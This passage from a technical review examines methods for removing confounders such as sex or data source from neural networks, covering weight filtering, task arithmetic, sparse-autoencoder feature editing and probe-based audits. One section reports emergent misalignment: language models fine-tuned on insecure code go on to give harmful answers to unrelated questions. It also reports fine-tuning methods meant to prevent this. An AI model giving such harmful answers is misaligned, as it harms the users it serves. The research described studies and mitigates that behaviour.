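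The rise in accuracy is also odd. If a confounder predicts the label equally well in training and test data, a network that stops using it should do worse or stay the same, as in the worked example. A gain on such a test set needs another explanation, possibly that deleting weights reduces overfitting in a network trained on few patients. Deleting a random fifth of the top layer would have tested this, but Wang and colleagues compared the filtered network only with the intact one.

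In the EEG study, all ten students watched the same ten clips, five of them confusing. If the label records the type of clip, student identity has no association with it and is not a confounder in the sense used here. The gain of 1.7 percentage points is also small, equal to about two of the 100 viewings if accuracy is counted per viewing, and the 73.3% came from an earlier publication.

### Filtering a whole language model

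The top layer holds only a small part of a modern network's weights. Sheng, Ding and colleagues therefore looked for confounder weights throughout the 12-layer BERT model in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025). The task was to detect dementia from speech transcripts, and the confounder was the speaker's sex.

Sheng and colleagues' Extended Confounding Filter trains BERT to predict dementia, then retrains it to predict sex. At first only the classification layer is free to change, then the layer below as well, and so on down to the embeddings, the table of word vectors at the input. Each time, the method deletes the 15% of weights in each freed matrix that changed most. Sheng and colleagues retrained on sex using only healthy people's transcripts, so that signs of dementia could not help to predict sex. CF-Net's HIV experiment applied the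 same restriction to its adversary.

Deleting weights only in the classification layer, as Wang and colleagues did, was not enough to correct the bias. Deleting weights in the upper layers did little harm and sometimes raised the dementia score. Deletions in the lower layers did more harm, and deleting a small fraction of the embeddings changed performance drastically.

The second method, the Dual Filter, trains two copies of the same pretrained model, one on dementia and one on sex. It ranks the weights of each copy by how much they changed, across the whole network except the classification layer, and takes the top k per cent of each ranking. It then deletes weights from the dementia model using one of three masks:

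- The **intersection mask** contains weights that changed a lot in both copies.
- The **difference mask** contains weights that changed a lot for sex but not for dementia.
- The **union** of these two contains every weight that changed a lot for sex.

The main data came from DementiaBank, in which older people describe a picture. Sheng and colleagues trained at α = 0.2, so most of the dementia cases were men, and tested at α = 5. The intact model had an AUPRC of 0.82, and its false positive rates for women and men differed by 0.22. Deleting 10% of the weights with the intersection mask reduced this gap to 0.03 and lowered the AUPRC only to 0.80.

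This is a large improvement in fairness for a small loss, but it comes from very few people's data. The dataset has one transcript from each of 290 participants, and each setting used 480 training, 120 validation and 150 test records. Sheng and colleagues therefore had to sample many transcripts more than once, and they acknowledge that the duplicates weaken their findings. According to the group counts in their appendix, the training set at α = 0.2 needs 200 records of healthy women, but the dataset has only 57. The test set needs about 62 healthy men, and there are only 41.

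The same test set contains only 12 or 13 records of healthy women. If the model classifies one of these records differently, the women's false positive rate changes by about 8 percentage points, so in a single test set two or three records could account for the whole improvement. Records duplicated across the training and test sets would also inflate the scores, and Sheng and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by participant before sampling.

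AUPRC depends only on how the model ranks people, while the false positive rate depends on the cut-off. If the deletions lowered everyone's predicted risk, few healthy people of either sex would be flagged and the gap in false positive rates would close, even if the ranking still depended on sex. True positive rates would help to rule this out, but the paper reports only false positive rates and the average difference in predictions between the sexes. That difference shrank on balanced test data, but lowering everyone's predictions could also have caused this.

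### Subtracting what the network learned about the confounder

Deleting a weight is a crude edit in a pretrained model. Training BERT on a few hundred transcripts changes most of its weights only slightly, so setting one to zero mostly deletes what the model learned from its original text. Task arithmetic undoes only the change. If θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ_C for the weights after further training to predict the confounder, the difference between them is called a task vector:

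$$\tau_C = \theta_C - \theta_0$$

A second copy, trained on the diagnosis, gives τ_Y in the same way. The corrected network has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \tau_Y - \lambda\,\tau_C$$

where λ sets how much to subtract. As *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) points out, users can add or remove behaviours in this way without training the combined network again. They can also try many values of λ cheaply.

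Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, applied the idea to text from two sources, with the source as the confounder. TAPER, the first of two methods, subtracts a task vector for the source. DAPPER is a variant for training data in which most of the positive cases come from one source. To save memory, Ding trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of additions to them. These additions serve as the task vector. Ding tested the methods with the language models RoBERTa and Llama 2 on detecting distorted thinking in text messages, hate speech, and drug abuse in clinical notes. Ding concluded that both methods could make performance more stable as α changed, and that DAPPER also improved performance under the most extreme shifts.

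The right λ depends on how strongly the network uses the confounder. In the worked example, the network gives C a weight of 1.61. If τ_C changes only this weight, subtracting 1.61 leaves only T, and subtracting less leaves some of the shortcut. Subtracting 3.22 gives C a weight of −1.61, so being a man raises the predicted risk of illness. This is the best possible rule at α = 1/5, where its AUROC is 0.90, but at α = 5 its AUROC is 0.24. Excessive subtraction therefore improves the score on a test with a fully reversed association, and only tests at several values of α can reveal the excess.

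### Why HyPA linearises the confounder update

Subtraction assumes that the weight change for C has the same effect whatever weights it is applied to. This may not hold in a neural network, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. A task vector learned from the pretrained weights may have a different effect after training on the diagnosis has changed those weights, and subtracting it might not have the opposite effect of adding it.

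In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng and colleagues address this with Hybrid Prompt Arithmetic (HyPA). They freeze all the language model's weights and train only a prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the input text. For GPT-2, the main model they tested, they train about 77,000 numbers instead of 124 million. Below, θ stands for the prompt.

HyPA first trains the prompt on the task in the ordinary way, which gives θ_Y. It then replaces the network f with its linear approximation around θ_Y:

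$$f_{\text{lin}}(X;\, \theta_Y + \tau) = f(X;\, \theta_Y) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(X;\, \theta_Y)$$

The gradient in the last term shows how a small change in each number of the prompt would alter the output. Training finds the τ that makes this approximation predict C, and HyPA subtracts a multiple of it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_Y - \lambda\,\tau_C$$

In the approximation, τ appears in only one product, so subtracting it exactly reverses the effect of adding it. An update learned from θ_Y also describes how the trained classifier responds to the confounder, whereas one learned from θ₀ describes a network that has not yet learned the task. In practice, the reversal is only approximate, because HyPA puts the new prompt into the real network, and a large λ can move the prompt beyond the range in which the approximation is accurate.

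Linear training also predicted the task less well than ordinary training on every dataset Sheng and colleagues tried, so they linearise only the confounder update.

Sheng and colleagues want predictions that are independent of C given Y, but they train τ_C on all the records, which does not fully match that aim. When Y and C are associated, features that indicate the label also help to predict C, as T does in the worked example, so subtracting τ_C may weaken those features too. Training τ_C on records with one label at a time, as in the dementia study, would reduce this problem.

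### Results for HyPA

Sheng and colleagues tested HyPA on five collections of text, with the balanced design of the worked example and five random seeds per setting. The MIMIC task was to predict from hospital notes whether a patient would be discharged or die. Civil Comments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and the confounder was whether a comment mentioned Black identity. The table shows the AUPRC when the test α was the reciprocal of the training α. Guessing gives an AUPRC of 0.5. "Ordinary" and "linear" mean that they trained both updates with that method, while HyPA combines the two methods.

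| Data | Confounder | α in training | Ordinary | Linear | HyPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, drug abuse | Hospital | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| | | 5 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MIMIC | Sex | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | | 5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Hate speech | Source of text | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| | | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Civil Comments | Black identity mentioned | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
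| | | 5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Amazon reviews, sentiment | Type of product | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| | | 5 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

HyPA beat ordinary prompt arithmetic in all ten rows, but some of the gains were small compared with the variation between seeds, such as the standard deviation of 0.20 on the clinical notes at α = 5. The gain was largest on Civil Comments at α = 0.2, where the score rose from near chance to 0.79. The average score over the whole range of test shifts also rose, from 0.75 to 0.85, so the gain was not just the result of subtracting too much. At α = 5, the average rose only from 0.82 to 0.83.

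On MIMIC, HyPA scored below 0.5 in one setting and barely above it in the other, probably because the model had little besides the confounder to predict from. No version averaged above 0.57 across all the test shifts, and the model read at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each patient's notes. With fully linear training, scores on MIMIC varied least with α, but only because they stayed close to chance.

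The table compares only ways of subtracting, so it doesn't show how much subtraction improves on no correction. Sheng and colleagues also report that HyPA beat several standard methods on nearly all the datasets. For the clinical notes, a rough comparison is possible with Ding's experiments on the same corpus. There, an uncorrected logistic regression that used only which words occurred in a note scored 0.90 at the worst shift after training at α = 5. HyPA with GPT-2 scored 0.65. The test samples were not identical, but a difference this large suggests that some of what HyPA repairs is a weakness of the prompted GPT-2.

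The benefit also disappeared in the largest model tested. The next table gives averages over the clinical notes and the hate speech data, with both training values of α and a range of test values.

| Model | Ordinary prompt arithmetic | HyPA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.818 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.913 | 0.912 |

Sheng and colleagues do not establish the cause, but suggest that it may be the models' depth or architecture, or the fixed prompt length. Perhaps the larger model finds better signs of the label, so the confounder matters less, as it would in the worked example if T were more reliable. The larger network may also already respond almost linearly to small changes in the prompt, in which case linearising the update would add nothing.

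Choosing λ is hard because nobody knows the future α. Sheng and colleagues chose the value with the best AUPRC in the worse-performing confounder group, using validation data with the same α as the training data. This criterion couldn't distinguish between values of λ in the worked example, because within one sex the weight of C adds the same amount to every patient's score, so the ranking is the same for every λ. Real networks are less simple, and choosing λ this way seems to reduce performance only modestly. In the one setting where they report results for both methods of choosing λ, using the test data instead raised HyPA's average score only from 0.75 to 0.78.

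### Do the task and the confounder use different weights?

Confounder Filtering assumes that the weights that matter for predicting the confounder mostly don't matter for the main task. Wang and colleagues supported this with a plot of eight top-layer weights, which changed in different patterns when the network learned the task and when it learned the confounder. Any two tasks would probably produce different patterns, so the plot is weak evidence that deleting the confounder's weights would preserve performance on the main task.

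The assumption can fail even when the task and the confounder are completely distinct. Suppose the network in the worked example stores the same information as R = (T + C, T − C). The top-layer weights are then 1.35 and −0.26, and each affects how the network uses both the sign of disease and sex. Retraining on sex moves the second weight further, three times as far on the first step, so the filter deletes it. This leaves 1.35(T + C), which weights sex and the sign of disease equally. At α = 1/5, the AUROC is 0.43, compared with 0.24 for the intact network and 0.75 for T alone.

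LEACE would treat the two versions alike, because it looks for a direction in the representation, whether or not that direction coincides with a single feature. Subtraction has the same advantage over deletion, since a task vector can change many weights by different amounts. But it still requires the two updates to act separately. The theory behind task arithmetic requires different tasks to concern different inputs, as Sheng and colleagues note, but a confounder and a diagnosis have to come from the same scan or text. One of their results suggests that sharing inputs matters. HyPA usually worked better when they computed the confounder update around θ_Y, but on MIMIC it worked better around the initial prompt. They tentatively suggest that signs of the label and the confounder are strongly entangled in MIMIC, so an update computed after task training contains too much of the task.

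In the dementia study, Sheng and colleagues directly measured the overlap between the weights that changed most for dementia and those that changed most for sex. They took the top 15% of weights in each matrix for each task and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. Two random sets of that size would give a ratio of about 0.08. In the lower layers, the overlap was concentrated in the attention matrices, which combine information from different words. In the upper layers, it was greater in the feed-forward matrices, which process each word's vector separately, and it rose sharply in the last layer.

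They interpret the overlap as entanglement between dementia and sex. Some of it may instead arise because certain weights change a lot whatever the model learns. Training a third copy on an irrelevant label would show how much overlap to expect from that alone. Genuine overlap is also likely when the training data are confounded, because a model trained on dementia at α = 0.2 can use sex to help predict the diagnosis.

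All three masks had similar effects, and the intersection mask produced the improvement from 0.22 to 0.03. This fits poorly with the idea that sex has its own weights, because the difference mask should then remove the bias and the intersection mask should ruin the diagnosis. The dementia model may have learned to use sex through the shared weights. Another possibility is that BERT has so many redundant weights that removing almost any 10% of them does little harm, in which case a small fall in AUPRC is no evidence that the mask removed the right weights. Sheng and colleagues did not test random masks of the same size, which would help to decide between these explanations.

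Other methods, such as ModDiffy and ConGater, add small modules to a language model and train them with a joint loss to remove a chosen attribute. These methods create a separation between the task and the confounder instead of relying on ordinary training to produce one, but they need extra training objectives, which the filters and task arithmetic avoid. Sheng and colleagues compared both methods with their own filters after training at α = 3 and testing at α = 1/3. The difference mask gave the best balance between AUPRC and the false positive gap on DementiaBank, and the Extended Confounding Filter did so on a second dataset of 394 interviews with 70 people. ModDiffy and ConGater did worse, but this is weak evidence against them because Sheng and colleagues changed only one parameter of each from its default and used the same heavily duplicated samples.

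## What can be done when the confounder has no labels?

Almost every method so far needs the value of the confounder C for at least some cases, whether to train an adversary, compute a penalty, fit an eraser or find the weights to change. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting networks that rely on confounders, and all but one need both Y and C for each case. But a hospital may not record a known confounder, such as whether an X-ray shows a chest drain, and a confounder that nobody has noticed can't be labeled.

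Without labels, a method needs another way to tell which features are legitimate. Some methods ask a person or a language model what the network's features mean. Others assume that a network trained in the ordinary way has already learned the confounder, and use that network's mistakes to find it.

### Judging features by hand

A person can judge a feature only if it has a recognisable meaning, and the individual numbers inside a network rarely do. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them in a more readable form. If h is the list of numbers that one layer computes for an input, the SAE approximates it as

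$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Each feature is a fixed direction v_i, and f_i is its strength in this input. An SAE has many more features than h has dimensions, but training penalises the sum of the f_i, so only a few features are active at once. People work out what a feature means by reading the texts where it is most active.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAEs to remove a confounder from a text classifier. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

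1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, and use gradients to estimate how much its loss would change if each feature were zero.
2. Ask a person to inspect the features that matter most and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data without those features.

The test used short biographies and a small language model, Pythia-70M. Every training biography described a male professor or a female nurse, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Gender labels would not have helped, because they would have been identical to the profession labels. Of the 67 features that influenced the classifier, Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.

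The table shows the results in per cent on test data with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among those four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Prediction matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
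| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well here as choosing them with gender labels. The SAE was essential because Marks and colleagues could interpret almost none of the individual neurons. Retraining could have made the classifier rely on gender again, since using gender still improved accuracy on the training data, but the deleted features apparently held most of the gender information that the classifier could easily use.

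This case was easy to judge, however, because the word "she" is clearly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse, and Marks and colleagues had built the confounder into the data themselves. A doctor who looks at a feature of a brain scan may not know whether it reflects ageing or disease. The SAEs also missed 1 to 15% of the variance in the network's activations, and a confounder could remain there undetected.

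Accuracy on the training population will not reveal a wrong choice. In the worked example, mistakenly deleting the real sign T would leave accuracy at 83%, while correctly deleting sex would lower it to 75%.

SHIFT has since become a benchmark for SAEs. Deleting features from a biased classifier can close part of the accuracy gap between it and an ideal classifier, and *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the score as the share of the gap closed. By this measure, SHIFT closed 86% of the gap in profession accuracy before retraining. *Aligned Training* (2026) found that the score depends on how the SAE was trained and how many features it activates at once, so even a perfect judge of features could still fail with an SAE whose features mix the confounder with the task.

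### Asking a language model to judge

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to inspect features, which is slow to do by hand. They tested this on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays from CheXpert. The training set had 576 images with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, and 576 with neither. They trained an SAE on the representations of RAD-DINO, took the 120 features that best separated the two classes, and had Claude Opus 5.5 score how likely each was to be spurious.

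They used the highest-scoring features to sort a set of images into those with and without the suspected confounder, and computed the direction v between the two groups. They then penalized the new classifier for relying on v. For a linear classifier with weights w, the simplest penalty is λ(wᵀv)².

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with balanced training data. Several versions of the penalty reached 56.0% or more when they covered up to eight directions instead of one. Prompting the model for tubes and drains worked about as well as prompting it for anything that was not evidence of a collapsed lung. With the second prompt, the model also picked out heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders, so this approach might find confounders that nobody had thought of.

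Fel and colleagues still used drain labels to balance the images they sorted, and they chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

A poor selection method can miss the confounder. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) selected three attention heads in a chest X-ray network by how narrowly they focused, not by what they represented. Switching them off changed 9.8% of predictions on images with spurious annotations and 11.7% on normal images. The edit disturbed the network without specifically reducing its use of the annotations.

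### Blocking directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the confounder. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, instead try to stop a language model from learning it. Their method, CAFT, starts with directions that someone has interpreted and judged undesirable. These come from an SAE or from a principal component analysis (PCA) of the model's activations. If the columns of V are these directions, at right angles and with length 1, CAFT replaces the activations h at chosen layers with

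$$h - V V^\top h$$

throughout fine-tuning. Training then cannot reward the model for using those directions. The finished model runs without the projection.

The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) explain this as confounding, because every training example combines the task with the persona of a malicious programmer and the model learns both. The same insecure code does not have this effect when the examples present it as teaching material.

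In the reported results for a 32-billion-parameter model, 4.0% of answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.5% after CAFT with PCA directions and 2.4% after CAFT with SAE directions. With CAFT, the model also learned the intended task of writing insecure code less well. The share of insecure code it wrote on new prompts fell from 93.9% to 84.8% with PCA directions and 87.3% with SAE directions.

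Independent tests of CAFT have been less favourable. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods in nine experiments that each paired a desired trait with an undesired one. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two than the best methods, although the confidence intervals were wide. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), CAFT only modestly reduced the biases that fine-tuning had left in models' activations.

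One possible reason is that a network can store the same information in another direction. Fel and colleagues observed this in a network that classified birds photographed against land or water. When they penalised a fixed direction for the background, the network moved the background information to a different direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%, but this required pictures of the same birds against both backgrounds, which amounts to labelling C for a small set of images.

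Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied a similar method to models that use hospital notes to predict death within 30 days of discharge. They subtracted SAE features that a language model had classified in three separate runs as artefacts of formatting or anonymisation. AUROC was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning in five of the eight main comparisons, by up to 0.026, and slightly lower in the other three. Where the gain was largest, deleting the artefacts from the text before training did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.858 for subtracting features.

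All the notes came from one hospital, so these gains do not show that the model would do better elsewhere. Mu and Chen also blocked an equal number of features related to mortality, and performance fell. This shows that blocking the wrong features can hurt performance, but blocking random features would have been a better test of whether the choice of artefacts mattered.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT blocks the whole concept, which the model may need for legitimate purposes, when only its new association with the task is harmful. Their alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and finds the strongest direction in each matrix of weight changes, given by its top singular vectors u and v. It then starts again from the original model and removes that direction from every gradient G:

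$$G \leftarrow G - (u^\top G v)\, u v^\top$$

GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the confounder pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the task is varied and spreads over many directions. On insecure code, it reduced misaligned answers to 0.0% and kept the task score at 92.3%. The assumption would be risky for a diagnosis that depends on one clear sign, because the strongest direction might then come from the disease, and GRASP would stop the network from learning it.

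### Inferring groups from a network's mistakes

Nobody needs to interpret features if the training cases themselves can be sorted into useful groups. Invariant learning uses data from several "environments", such as hospitals, in which the confounder is related to the label in different ways. It looks for a representation that means the same thing in each environment E:

$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r,\, E=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r,\, E=2)$$

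Unlike marginal and conditional independence, this condition concerns the distribution of the label given the representation. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed EIIL, a method for creating the environments when nobody has recorded them. EIIL trains a reference model in the ordinary way, then divides the training cases into two groups so that the reference model violates the condition as badly as possible. It then trains a new model, using the two groups as the environments.

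They prove that if the reference model uses only the confounder, the best division puts the cases where C agrees with Y in one group and the rest in the other. In the worked example, the first group would contain the 500 ill women and 500 healthy men, and the second would contain the 100 ill men and 100 healthy women. Sex predicts Y correctly for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, while T predicts it correctly for 75% of each group. An invariant learner would therefore drop sex and keep T.

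One test used images of coloured digits. The label depended on the digit's shape, but 25% of the labels were wrong, and in the training data colour matched the label more often than shape did. The association with colour was reversed in the test data. Accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary training, 65.5% with invariant learning on the true environments, and 68.4% with EIIL. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method trained with group labels. On toxic online comments, EIIL raised it from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for the method trained with group labels, but Creager and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings for this test.

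Other methods also start from the cases that a first model handles badly. Just Train Twice gives the first model's errors more weight in a second round of training. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for training cases whose predictions flip when the inputs change slightly, on the theory that the network has memorised these exceptions instead of applying its general rule to them. Rebalancing the data with these cases raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels at any stage, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used. But a mislabelled scan or a rare form of the disease could also be an exception, and might be hard to distinguish from a case that contradicts the confounder.

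All these methods need some training cases that break the link between the confounder and the label. If the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, a model that relies on gender makes no mistakes on it, and there is no group of exceptions to find.

EIIL also fails if the reference model has learned the right feature. Suppose T were right for 90% of patients in the worked example, so that ordinary training followed T. Dividing the patients by the model's errors would make T right for everyone in one group and nobody in the other, while sex would be right for 83% in both. The invariant learner would keep sex and discard T, the sign of disease. Creager and colleagues saw this failure with the coloured digits when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary training then relied on shape and did well.

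### Why the data alone cannot decide

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that this weakness is unavoidable. Their example has two yes-or-no features and data pooled from two environments in equal amounts. The first feature matches the label in 75% of cases and the second in 85%. Two different histories could explain this:

- The first feature is the real one and is right 75% of the time everywhere. The second is spurious, and is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
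- The second feature is the real one and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The first is spurious, and is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The pooled data are identical in both cases, so any algorithm must choose the same features for both and be wrong in at least one. Lin and colleagues' theorem extends this to any pooled data in which the spurious features are associated with the label. It is one of several results on when data can identify the right features.

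They demonstrated the problem by reversing the roles of shape and colour in the digit experiment. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Shape is real, colour spurious | Colour is real, shape spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant learning, true environments known | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL's success on the original digits therefore came from the assumption that the feature a model relies on after ordinary training is the wrong one. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar impossibility for graph data and reports that two methods that infer environments did worse on such data than ordinary training.

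More data of the same kind cannot make up for the missing labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports simulations in which worst-group accuracy stayed low even as the sample grew, if the environments did not differ in an informative way.

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, divides the data using an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Z must add no information about the label once the real features are known. Also, for every spurious feature, at least one division based on Z must produce groups in which that feature relates differently to the label. They tested ZIN on detecting smiles in photographs, with gender as an unlabelled confounder. Accuracy on the worst test set was 47.6% with ordinary training and 50.5% with EIIL. ZIN reached only 47.6% when Z was a single extra annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but 67.3%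 with seven annotations. Invariant learning with gender labels reached 75.0%.

In medicine, the date of a scan might serve as Z. The hospital's name would often violate the first condition, because an ambiguous scan is more likely to mean disease at a hospital where the disease is more common.

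## How can one tell whether the confounder is gone?

No test can prove that a representation R contains no information about a confounder C, such as a patient's sex. If a classifier can predict C from R, the information is there, but if it fails, a better classifier might still succeed. Methods that pass a weak test often fail a stronger one, so it matters which test a study used.

### The adversary's own failure

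The adversary's accuracy is an unreliable check on whether adversarial training has removed the confounder, because information about the confounder can remain even when the adversary does no better than guessing. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the writer's race, for which dialect served as a proxy. Race and sentiment were unrelated in the data. The adversary's accuracy ended at 49.0%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It identified race correctly 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so the training had removed only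 part of the information.

A likely reason new classifiers do better than the adversary is that they can train for as long as necessary on a fixed representation, while the adversary has to learn from one that changes at every step. Overfitting does not explain the gap. When Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested new classifiers entirely within the network's training data, accuracy was still between 58% and 64% across four pairs of task and attribute.

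Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the network could no longer learn its task. When race and mood were associated (α = 4), larger adversaries did worse than the standard one, raising the new classifier's accuracy from 61% to between 64 and 69%.

### Fresh probes, linear and nonlinear

A linear probe trained after removal is a better check, but it cannot test LEACE on the data that LEACE was fitted to, because the formula guarantees that the probe will fail there. He et al. measured how much such a probe misses on their 85 pairs of face attributes. After LEACE, the probe's AUROC on the fitting data was exactly 0.5 for every pair. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the network that supplied the representations, and small nonlinear networks averaged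 0.86 to 0.90.

Parikh and colleagues found the same problem on chest X-rays. In an exploratory comparison, they tried 51 configurations of various methods on the edema task and probed the results for sex. The table shows part of that comparison, with ranges where they tried several settings.

| Method | AUROC for edema | AUROC of the probe for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.96 |
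| LEACE | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| LEACE on random nonlinear features | 0.82–0.84 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Fair normalizing flows | 0.77–0.84 | 0.56–0.85 |
| Several adversaries | 0.81–0.83 | 0.52–0.77 |
| MMD penalty | 0.80–0.82 | 0.51–0.65 |
| Hilbert-Schmidt penalty | 0.77–0.82 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Obliviator | 0.75–0.76 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Same output for every patient | 0.50 | 0.50 |

LEACE left sex as readable as it was after ordinary training. Applying LEACE to random nonlinear features brought linear probes near chance, but nonlinear probes still predicted sex well. As the last row shows, a probe's failure means little unless the model can still make the diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues used one random seed and caution that the results do not show general limits of these methods.

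One method in the comparison added random noise to the representation. A probe given one noisy copy of each patient's representation scored close to 0.5, but the method failed when Parikh and colleagues tested the average representation or repeated copies. An audit therefore has to consider everything a user of the network could obtain.

In separate experiments with eight adversary strengths and five seeds, neither DANN nor its conditional version removed information about sex. Probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. But the gap in edema error rates between the sexes was only 0.03 with DANN, so a small gap is not evidence that the information is gone. Parikh and colleagues add that such gaps sometimes shrink only because diagnosis gets worse for everyone.

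### Probing within each label

Even an ideal probe can mislead when the disease is more common in one group, because the diagnosis itself then predicts the confounder. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports this problem in a network that judged whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words such as "never" as the confounder. Under adversarial training, the probe's accuracy fell only to roughly the share of cases in which label and confounder agreed. A network that had kept only task features would give the same probe accuracy, but this one still relied on negation.

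He and colleagues calculate how well the label alone predicts the confounder. With π₁ and π₀ as the prevalences in the two groups, the AUROC is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|\pi_1 - \pi_0|}{2}$$

In the worked example, the best score for predicting C from the label alone is 0.83. If R is independent of C given the label, no probe on R can exceed this score in the population. A higher score therefore shows that R contains information about C beyond what the label explains, but a lower score does not rule this out.

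Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are ill, and that a feature equals 1 for ill women and healthy men and 0 for everyone else. The feature is equally common in both sexes, so a probe that receives only this feature cannot predict sex better than chance. But the feature and the diagnosis together determine the patient's sex exactly. Detecting such information requires testing the ill and the healthy separately.

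Parikh and colleagues' results on Dutch census data show how much the two kinds of probe can differ. After they enforced marginal independence, the strongest probe for sex scored 0.52 overall but 0.79 within a label, slightly more than the 0.77 after ordinary training. After they enforced conditional independence, it scored 0.68 overall and 0.56 within a label. The label alone would give 0.71 overall, so the 0.68 does not show that the method failed.

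He and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the confounder was a chest tube. The next table shows the AUROC for detecting the tube in new patients. The first row shows the better result from a linear and a nonlinear classifier, neither of which received the diagnosis. The other classifiers also received the true diagnosis and were scored only on comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis.

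| Test | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Within each label | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Within each label, linear classifier only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The score of 0.771 within labels shows that LEACE leaves confounder information beyond what the diagnosis implies. A hospital would miss this if it only compared the overall score of 0.804 with the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. The overall scores in the first row also make TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, although the two leave about the same amount of information within labels. TC-LEACE scores higher overall because it deliberately keeps the association between the confounder and the diagnosis.

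Testing within labels requires enough patients with every combination of label and confounder. Each of He and colleagues' test sets had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. They also recommend reporting each label separately, because an average over labels can hide one in which the confounder is easy to predict. Elazar and Goldberg took the simpler precaution of training and testing their probes on data in which label and confounder were unrelated, so that predicting the label could not help predict the confounder. This avoids false alarms, but it would miss the feature that marks ill women and healthy men.

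### When a probe guides the removal

The same weakness is more harmful when a method such as INLP uses the probe to decide what to delete. Kumar and colleagues prove that a linear probe may use task features even when the confounder's features alone would give perfect accuracy.

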